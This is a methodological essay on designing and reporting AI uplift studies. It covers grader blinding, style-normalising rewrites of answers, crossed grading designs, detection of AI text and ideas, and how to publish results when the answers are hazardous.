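In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists guessed whether diagnostic material came from an AI system or a junior colleague. They were right in 407 cases, wrong in 378 and unsure in 734. The paper reports a blinding index of 0.007 for the AI group and −0.031 for the junior radiologists. The total counts give 0.019, which should lie between the two groups' values and would if the second were +0.031, so its sign may be reversed. Either way, the blinding was good, but a heart measurement or a diagnosis contains far fewer cues about its source than a page of prose.

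Studies should publish the counts as well as the index, partly so that readers can catch such slips. Readers can also see from the counts when the index is low because many answers were "don't know". Six correct guesses, two wrong ones and 32 "don't know" answers give an index of only 0.1, even though three-quarters of the guesses were correct, as in the first example.

### When graders guess "AI" because an answer is good

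Graders can guess correctly who had AI help without recognizing AI prose. If AI access improves answers, a grader who guesses "AI" for every good answer will often be right, even if rewriting has removed every stylistic clue.

In this invented example, 70 of the 100 answers in the AI arm are good, and 30 of the 100 in the control arm are. The table compares graders who guess the arm only from an answer's quality with graders who guess only from its style.

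| Answers | Guessed "AI", going by quality | Guessed "AI", going by style |
|---|---|---|
| 70 good, AI arm | 70 | 49 |
| 30 good, control arm | 30 | 9 |
| 30 poor, AI arm | 0 | 21 |
| 70 poor, control arm | 0 | 21 |

Graders who go by style and graders who go by quality both guess "AI" for 70 of the AI arm's answers and 30 of the control arm's, so the index is 0.4 in each arm for both kinds of grader. But only the graders who go by style could have biased the scores by recognizing AI text, because the others based their guesses on the quality they had just scored.

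Clinical trials also have this problem, because patients who recover tend to guess that they had the real drug. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (2009) notes that CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, recommended testing whether blinding had worked. The 2010 version of CONSORT dropped the recommendation, citing a lack of evidence for such tests and doubts about their validity. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* still sorts acupuncture trials by Bang's blinding index, but cautions that its label "unblinded" means only that more people guessed correctly.

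Comparing answers of equal quality separates the two explanations. Among the good answers in the table, graders who go by quality guess "AI" equally often in both arms, while graders who go by style guess "AI" for 70 percent of the AI arm's good answers and 30 percent of the control arm's. Researchers can calculate *t* − *f* within each band of scores and average the results.

The scores for this comparison should come from a different grader than the guesses, because a grader who marked down suspected AI text would put those answers in the wrong band. Even then, scores are imprecise, and AI-arm answers that score 7 may really be slightly better than control answers that score 7. A small remaining difference therefore isn't strong evidence that graders can recognize AI help.

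A pilot can reduce the problem further by using experts who will not grade in the main study. They guess who had AI help immediately after reading each pilot answer, before they see the rubric. At that point they haven't worked out how good the answer is, although a glaring mistake will still influence their guess. The radiologists in the brain-scan trial also guessed first, but they then diagnosed the same cases, so their guesses could have influenced their diagnoses.

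The pilot can also show how much the rewriting achieved. Half the experts guess from the original answers and the other half from rewritten versions of the same answers. If the rewrites are faithful, both versions have the same quality, so a fall in the index from, say, 0.6 to 0.3 would come from the loss of style cues.

Researchers can also show experts two short passages, one from each arm, that both earned full marks on the same rubric item, and ask which participant had AI access. Guessing would be right half the time. If experts are right on 60 of 100 independent pairs, the 95 percent interval for their accuracy is about 50 to 69 percent, so the test needs many pairs.

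The graders' stated reasons are another check. A reason like "covers every control" suggests that the guess was based on quality, and "sounds like ChatGPT" that it was based on style. But people don't always know what prompted a hunch, so these reasons should supplement the comparison between answers of equal quality, not replace it.

### How well people spot paraphrased AI text

Experienced readers can still recognize AI text after an AI has paraphrased it. Russell and colleagues gave their five frequent users of language models 30 human-written articles and 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles. On average, the readers labeled about 95 percent of the AI articles and 4 percent of the human ones as AI-written, and their majority vote was correct for all 60.

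Paraphrasing seems to have left AI vocabulary in place or even added to it. When readers correctly identified a paraphrased article as AI-written, they cited vocabulary in 88 percent of their explanations, compared with 69.8 percent for unparaphrased GPT-4o articles.

To make the AI articles harder to detect, the researchers then compiled the signs of AI writing that readers had listed into a guidebook and told a stronger model, o1-pro, to write articles that avoided them. The majority vote was again correct for every article, but the average reader now identified only 74 percent of the AI articles. Four readers identified between 87 and 100 percent, while the fifth, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, identified none.

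The two or three graders in an uplift study may not resemble the average reader. Researchers should test the actual graders if they can, and recruit pilot readers who often write with language models.

Unlike in style normalization, the researchers in this experiment paraphrased only the AI articles, so readers were comparing AI prose with untouched human prose. Paraphrasing AI text with AI doesn't make it sound human. This is compatible with the chance-level guessing that Si and colleagues found after a model had rewritten both the human and the AI proposals.

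### What software can still find after rewriting

Authorship studies show in more detail which cues survive rewriting. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, used software to match anonymous peer reviews to papers the reviewers had written. For each of 298 reviews, the program ranked a median of 414 candidate papers by technical content and writing style. A language model then rewrote the reviews, either lightly, to improve grammar and clarity, or heavily, into neutral academic English.

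| Reviews | Reviewer's paper in top 10 | Information from content | Information from style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Light rewrite | 56.7% | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Heavy rewrite | 49.7% | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits |

Random ranking would put the right paper in the top ten 5.3 percent of the time. The bits measure how much each kind of evidence improves on guessing. Heavy rewriting removed about 60 percent of the information from style but only 3 percent from content. The rewritten reviews also scored above 0.99 for similarity to the originals, although such scores can miss lost details.

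The 49.7 percent may understate how much remained recognizable, because Wang and Luo didn't adapt their program to rewritten text. On the original reviews, a version that used only content put the right paper in the top ten 59.4 percent of the time. Since the content barely changed, that version might have done better on the heavy rewrites than the full program, which the altered style could have misled. Human graders can likewise stop relying on cues that no longer help.

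Rewriting also weakens the traces of a writer's native language without removing them. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two models to classify scientific abstracts by the writer's language group, with eight groups that included American and British English. Before rewriting, the models had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.73 out of 1, depending on the model and the abstracts' publication period. After rewriting, the scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.57, still well above the roughly 0.13 expected from random guessing.

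Utami and Sasano used three prompts, ranging from proofreading to a full rewrite for publication, but averaged the results, so their figures can't show whether the stronger prompts hid more.

The average also hides large differences between groups. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, one model correctly identified only 53 percent of those by Chinese authors, down from 92 percent. But when it labeled an abstract Chinese, it was right 92 percent of the time, up from 84 percent. Rewriting disguised the origin of many abstracts but left the most distinctive ones recognizable. In an uplift study, a low index could likewise hide a few answers that graders identify with near certainty, so researchers should also calculate the index for high-confidence guesses alone.

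Frontier models can sometimes name the author of a text without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had a model paraphrase texts to disguise their authors' style. For peer reviews whose authorship had never been public, paraphrasing lowered two models' accuracy from about 41 percent to 15 percent. For research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author 34.7 percent of the time before paraphrasing and 31.4 percent after. When Claude Fable 5.2 named reviewers correctly, it tended to cite technical reasoning and earlier research in its explanations, and it cited layout more often when it was wrong.

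We can't use these percentages to predict how well an expert will guess a participant's arm. The programs identify individuals, using other texts by the same person or what a model learned about that person in training. A grader has never read anything by the participant before, and a randomized arm has no equivalent of a reviewer's research specialty. But the grader has only two options to choose between and reads many answers to the same task, which may make guessing easier. The finding most likely to carry over is that rewriting removes much more style than content.

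### Cues in the content

The content of a text can reveal AI help even when a person has written every word. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, IdeaLens, on outlines of documents, which keep the ideas but little of the wording. To test it, they had people write 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-written stories. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of these stories as having AI ideas, while Pangram, a leading detector of AI prose, flagged 8 percent as AI. These writers resemble participants who take a chatbot's advice but write the answer themselves.

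In the reverse case, a model wrote documents from detailed human outlines, much as a rewriter would reword a control participant's answer. IdeaLens flagged only 6.8 percent of these documents, compared with 94.9 percent when the model received only a topic. Pangram flagged 92.4 percent of the outline-based documents. A rewriter that makes every answer sound like AI could therefore defeat a prose detector and still leave the arms distinguishable by their ideas.

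Extracting claims into a list might make AI ideas easier to detect. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave IdeaLens the full text of the 50 stories instead of outlines, it flagged only 6 percent. They suspect that the full text contained more details the human writers had added, which made the ideas look human. IdeaLens was trained on outlines, so it may also be less accurate on full stories.

Frontier models can judge from a full text whether its ideas came from a human or an AI. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge a document's prose and ideas separately. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as human in 99.3 percent of documents with human ideas and AI prose, and as AI in 89.2 percent of documents written entirely by AI. Some of the AI prose was human text with very light edits, so the task was probably easier than it would be after a thorough rewrite.

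Such a model is a cheap first test of pilot answers. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as accurate, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, or about $3 for 110. If the model can tell the study arms apart by the ideas in their answers, stronger rewording is unlikely to help. Human graders still need testing if it can't, because they may notice other things.

Rajendhran and colleagues found that AI ideas tend to include details that would fit any similar subject, methods that sound specific but nobody could follow, and claims that go beyond the evidence, and to leave out costs and limitations. In a laboratory answer, "use appropriate controls and calibrated equipment" would fit the AI pattern, while "My thermometer stops at 50 °C, so the warmest tube will be at 45" would look human. These patterns were found in web documents of at least 500 words, and IdeaLens is weaker on short texts, so they may be fainter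 in a half-page procedure.

Some cues in the content are part of what the graders have to score. These examples use the yeast experiment and are invented:

- Characteristic mistakes: six participants ask the same chatbot, and all six propose water at 60 °C, which kills the yeast. The repeated mistake suggests a common source.
- Choice of method: control participants measure the gas with balloons, bubble counts or the height of the foam, while nearly everyone in the AI arm collects it in an upturned cylinder.
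- Breadth: AI-arm answers cover repeats, safety, cleaning and troubleshooting, while control answers describe only the main steps.

Removing these cues would mean correcting a mistake, replacing a method or cutting correct steps. Researchers can instead divide the answers among more graders, since a grader notices repeated mistakes and methods only after reading many answers. Each grader should still receive answers from both arms in equal proportion, or differences in strictness between graders could look like uplift.

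Graders will find it harder to notice how much an answer covers if they score one rubric item at a time and see only the relevant passage. This works for items they can judge from one line, such as the water temperature, but works badly for items that depend on the whole procedure, such as whether the steps are in a workable order. Someone also has to choose the passages without leaving out anything that would earn credit.

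## Grading both versions and reporting the result

Researchers can measure how much rewriting changed a study's result by having experts grade every answer twice, once as the participant wrote it and once after rewriting. Asking graders to guess which study arm each answer came from shows whether they can recognize AI help, and an audit shows whether the rewriter changed the content of participants' answers, but neither check measures the effect on the result.

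### The crossed design

In a crossed design, different graders score the two versions of each answer, so nobody grades the same content twice. The coordinator randomly splits the answers into two halves, each with equal numbers from both arms, and assigns them like this:

| | First half of the answers | Second half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | Original | Rewritten |
| Grader B | Rewritten | Original |

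If Grader A is half a point stricter than Grader B, both arms lose the same amount in both versions, so the strictness cancels out of the uplift. It would also cancel if A graded only originals and B graded only rewritten versions. But with that split, if A disliked AI prose more than B did, the difference between the graders would look like an effect of rewriting.

Graders should grade all the rewritten answers before they see any originals. Otherwise, a grader who has seen a chatbot's characteristic mistake in obvious chatbot prose would recognize the same mistake in a rewritten answer.

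The design gives three figures:

- original uplift = AI arm's mean − control arm's mean, on the original versions
- rewritten uplift = AI arm's mean − control arm's mean, on the rewritten versions
- difference = rewritten uplift − original uplift

In this invented example, each arm has 55 participants and the rubric has ten one-point items.

| Version | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
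| Original | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Rewritten | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Change | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

Because each answer is compared with its own rewrite, differences in ability between participants don't affect the −0.4 difference, but disagreement between graders does. If grades for the same answer have a standard deviation of one point, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 0.1. With two graders for each version, it would run from about −0.8 to just below zero.

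Grading 110 answers in both versions takes 110 hours at half an hour per grade, and two graders per version would double that. A study that already planned to use two graders per answer can instead have one grade the original and the other grade the rewritten version, without adding grading time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which at least two technical and two operational experts scored every plan. In such a study, one technical and one operational expert could grade the original version of each plan, and the others could grade the rewritten version.

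Disagreements between graders are harder to interpret in a crossed design. Gupta and colleagues called in another expert when two scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale. With this design, a gap that large could come from the rewrite, so the coordinator should check the rewrite before calling in another expert.

Some studies are too small for these methods. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares ten novices who used the company's Beam model with ten who used another model, Kimi K3. One expert scored all the protocols, but a crossed design needs at least two. Even with a second expert, if the grades varied as much, the interval around a difference of −0.4 would run from about −1.7 to 0.9.

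### What a difference of −0.4 can mean

Two explanations fit the example equally well. In one, the true uplift is 0.8 points. Graders gave the AI arm's original answers an extra 0.3 points for polish and took 0.1 off the control arm's for untidiness, and rewriting removed both biases. In the other, the true uplift is 1.2 points, but the rewriter dropped details worth 0.3 points from the AI arm's answers and filled gaps worth 0.1 in the control arm's.

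Even if the original and rewritten answers gave the same uplift, both estimates could be wrong. Suppose rewriting removes a 0.4-point bonus for AI prose but also removes detail worth 0.4 points from the control arm's answers. Both versions would then overstate the uplift by 0.4 points.

The audit can narrow this down if the reviewers record what each change is worth on the rubric. Suppose they find these changes:

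| | Points gained | Points lost | Net change per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 9 | 15 | −0.11 |
| Control arm | 17 | 14 | +0.05 |

These changes in content lowered the uplift by about 0.16 points. If the reviewers catch 80 percent of planted changes, the real figure would be closer to 0.2. That would account for half of the −0.4 difference, and the best estimate of the true uplift would be about 1.0, between the two graded results.

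The other half may come from style, but it also includes chance and any error in the audit. Not every effect of style is a bias against one arm, either. Graders may notice mistakes more easily in a clean text, just as Russell and Tao's readers noticed spelling errors more easily in print.

Graders' guesses about which arm each answer came from give some evidence about why the results for the two versions differ. If graders recognized AI help no better in the originals than in the rewritten versions, suspicion of AI text is unlikely to explain the difference. They could still have rewarded polish without wondering where it came from.

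### Showing the same content in several styles

A stronger design presents the same content in several styles and measures how much the score changes. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, used this idea to study why American students from richer families get higher marks for essays. They used 20,759 middle and high school essays that trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. Students who were not eligible for federal assistance scored an average of 0.67 points higher than eligible students.

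GPT-4o rewrote each essay at six levels of writing quality, instructed to keep the argument the same. For example, students "gotta do summer projects" at the lowest level, while schools "mandate the completion of summer projects" at the highest. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers discarded 0.2 to 4 percent of the rewrites at each level because their content had changed.

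No person graded the rewrites. A program trained on the raters' scores predicted what each version would have received. The researchers then split the gap between the groups into three parts:

- content: the gap in the average predicted score across an essay's six rewrites, which puts every essay through the same range of styles
- style: how much more the richer students' original wording added to their scores, relative to that average, than the poorer students' wording did
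- scoring: the difference between two versions of the program, one trained on each group's essays, when both scored the poorer students' essays

Content accounted for 69 percent of the gap, style for 26 percent and scoring for 5 percent.

This split depends on three assumptions. Content and style must make separate contributions that add up to the score, without affecting each other. The rewrites must preserve the content. And each level of rewriting must move both groups' scores by the same amount, apart from random variation. Kunievsky and Pertusi tested the third assumption by comparing levels. Moving an essay from a low level to a high one changed its predicted score by more than a point in some cases, but the change was nearly the same in both groups, though they differed slightly more at the lowest level.

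In an uplift study, that test would miss a detail that all six rewrites dropped from one group's essays, because it only compares the rewrites with one another. The loss would then count as a difference in content. The check on content is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o was judging its own work. In the paper's sample paragraph, a student's "ability to learn over the summer" became "a structured opportunity for summer learning" at the highest level. Adding "structured" changes an essay only slightly, but a similar addition to a laboratory procedure could earn a point.

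The share due to style also depends on the styles chosen. When Kunievsky and Pertusi used GPT-4o's default style instead of the six levels, it fell from 26 to 19 percent. They also describe a simpler split that uses one neutral rewrite and needs neither the first nor the third assumption. The arithmetic is the same as in the crossed design, so in the example 0.8 points of the uplift would count as content and 0.4 as style. These labels are correct only if the rewrite is faithful.

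Another problem with comparing an original to a single restyled version is that the rewriter may also fix typos or make other changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *RATE* when testing reward models, which are programs that score AI responses. They had a language model rewrite each response to change one feature, such as sentiment, and then rewrite the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the side effects they share.

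This works if the rewrite's side effects are the same in both directions and don't interact with the feature under test. The first condition could easily fail with laboratory answers, because a model tends to add details when it turns a plain answer into chatbot prose and to remove them when it does the reverse.

An uplift study could combine these ideas in a pilot on a harmless task. A rewriter puts each of 100 answers into three styles: a chatbot's headings and bullets, plain numbered steps, and an untidy paragraph. Auditors check all three versions, and each grader sees only one version of any answer. If the average scores are 5.6, 5.5 and 5.3, style alone can move a score by 0.3 points. If grades vary as much as before, the interval for that difference would run from about 0.0 to 0.6. At ten minutes per short answer, the 300 grades would take 50 hours.

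The pilot uses real graders, which is its main advantage over the essay study. A program trained on students' essays can't show how a biologist reacts to a procedure that sounds like ChatGPT.

### Alternatives when rewriting is too risky

If no available rewriter passes the audit, researchers can change what the graders score instead. The easiest change is to use narrower rubric items, like the earlier check for 0.8 g of salt per 100 ml. A specialist has to write these items, and a sound method that nobody anticipated may get no credit.

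Narrowing the rubric can also change what the study measures. In Park and Han's comparison of Korean essays, students had the highest or joint-highest average for creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on those items. Keeping only the items on which readers agreed would have removed the ones on which students did best.

Another option is to copy out the participant's claims word for word, so that graders can score one rubric item at a time. This can't correct a participant's mistakes, but the wording may still reveal AI help. Extracting claims from 110 answers would take about 28 hours at 15 minutes per answer, plus time for a second person to check for missed passages.

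Adjusting for style statistically takes almost no extra work. Researchers measure features such as length and vocabulary, then estimate the uplift among answers with similar style. But AI access changes style and content together, so the adjustment can also remove uplift that came from better content. Suppose scores rise by half a point for every 100 words, and the AI arm's answers are 150 words longer. Adjusting for length would remove 0.75 points from an uplift of 1.2, even if the extra words were all correct steps that the AI had supplied.

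Kunievsky and Pertusi measured style with 355 features and content with embeddings. The style features could explain about 98 percent of the variation in scores that the content measure could explain. Part of this overlap is an artifact, because embeddings also capture some style, but adjusting for style would clearly have removed much of the content. Researchers should use this adjustment only as a secondary analysis.

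Measuring physical outcomes takes far more resources than grading written answers. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* offered each of its 153 participants 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of up to about 24,000 hours in an equipped laboratory. Only 4 of the 77 participants with language models and 5 of the 76 without them completed the main sequence of tasks, too few for a useful comparison.

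Recording partial progress recovered some information by showing that the group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But laboratory results don't simply replace written ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies, and recommends measuring planning and physical execution separately.

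### Choosing the primary version before grading

A study that grades both versions has two results, and researchers may be tempted to emphasize the more convenient one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming a single primary outcome before the experiment begins and, if researchers change it later, reporting both analyses. The primary outcome should specify whether it uses the grades for the original or the rewritten answers.

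The choice of primary version should depend on whether overstating or understating the uplift would be worse. In a misuse study, understating it could lead a company to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards, so the primary version should be the one the pilot suggests is less likely to understate it. If pilot graders marked down AI prose, the rewritten version should be primary. If they graded fairly but the rewriter kept repairing control participants' mistakes, the original should be primary.

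For a company that wants to advertise its assistant as a training aid, overstating the benefit is the worse mistake, so the same evidence would support the opposite choice.

If the pilot is inconclusive, researchers can set a rule that uses both versions. Gupta and colleagues used this kind of rule for two different comparisons, one of plans people wrote with the model from the start and one of plans they revised with it. They counted a result as material uplift only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percent of the scale.

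On a ten-point scale, a 10 percent threshold is one point. In the crossed example, uplift is 1.2 points for the original answers, which is above the threshold, and 0.8 points for the rewritten answers, which is below it. Leaving statistical significance aside, the study would report material uplift if only one version had to pass, but no material uplift if both did.

Suppose each version has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real danger. Requiring a positive result on both versions keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less, but detects a real danger only 60 to 80 percent of the time. Accepting a positive result on either version detects it at least 80 percent of the time, though the chance of a false alarm can reach 10 percent. For misuse, accepting either is usually better, because a false alarm normally leads only to more testing.

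The same reasoning applies to statistical thresholds. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a *p*-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold makes false claims of benefit less likely, but in a misuse study of fixed size, it also makes a real danger easier to miss.

Some researchers would do without such rules. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, which should describe in detail how AI changes people's behavior. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That is reasonable for a small pilot, but Amazon added safeguards and retested its model after Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in one domain. A company that ties its safeguards to a study's results has to decide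 in advance which results would trigger them.

### What to report

Clinical trials have had reporting checklists for decades, including CONSORT for results and SPIRIT for the plan written beforehand. Both have extensions for trials of AI systems, which list details to report, such as the algorithm's version. *Principles and Guidelines* adapts these to uplift studies. A study that rewrites answers with a language model has two AI systems to identify, the assistant it tests and the rewriter.

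For the invented study, a report could contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rewriter | Model, exact version, settings and dates of use; a new conversation for each answer |
| Instructions | The full prompt, the rules for cleaning text and the list of what must not change |
| Exclusions and failures | Refusals: none. Graded as originals after failed rewrites: AI arm 1 of 55, control arm 2 of 55 |
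| Audit | Rubric points gained and lost: AI arm 9 and 15, control arm 17 and 14; share of planted changes caught: 80 percent |
| Seeded errors | Silently corrected: AI-arm prose 3 of 75, control-arm prose 8 of 75 |
| Arm guesses | Correct, wrong and "don't know" for each arm and version |
| Results | All four means, both uplifts and their difference, with intervals |
| Primary version | Which one, why, and the date of registration |

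Researchers should show the exclusions in a flow diagram that follows each arm from the first participant to the last graded answer. They should also run the main analysis both with and without the answers that failed. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for reporting the blinding status of participants, administrators, graders and analysts, and a study with rewriting should also report it for the rewriter, the coordinator and the auditors.

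The headline claim should also name the version, as in "Among novices planning a yeast experiment, access to the assistant raised scores on rewritten answers by 0.8 points, compared with internet access alone." *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, also recommends that reports of small studies state what the experiment did and did not have the statistical power to show. For the invented study with one grader per version, that means stating that the difference between versions could be zero.

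### What to publish when the answers are hazardous

Most of that table is safe to publish even if the answers are not, because counts of failures, guesses and corrections don't show how to carry out a procedure. Researchers can also publish the rewriting prompt if they write it as general rules, without examples from the task.

The change log needs the most care of any record, because it shows how to fix errors in dangerous plans. Scores for individual rubric items can also be sensitive, since they show which steps novices get wrong. Researchers can instead publish total scores, along with all the originals, rewrites and audit notes from a harmless pilot, so that readers can see how the rewriter edits answers.

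Under the tiered reporting that Paskov and colleagues describe, vetted reviewers could read both versions of a random sample of the real answers, while the public would see the totals.

*Principles and Guidelines* makes the strength of a claim depend on how far others can check it. It sets out three levels: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, and verification by an independent party. A study with hazardous answers can't fully reach the second level, and the third normally builds on it. A cleared outside auditor could still confirm that the researchers registered the primary version before grading began, rerun the analysis on the secure data, and repeat part of the audit. The auditor would need to publish only the error rates and whether they matched those in the report.
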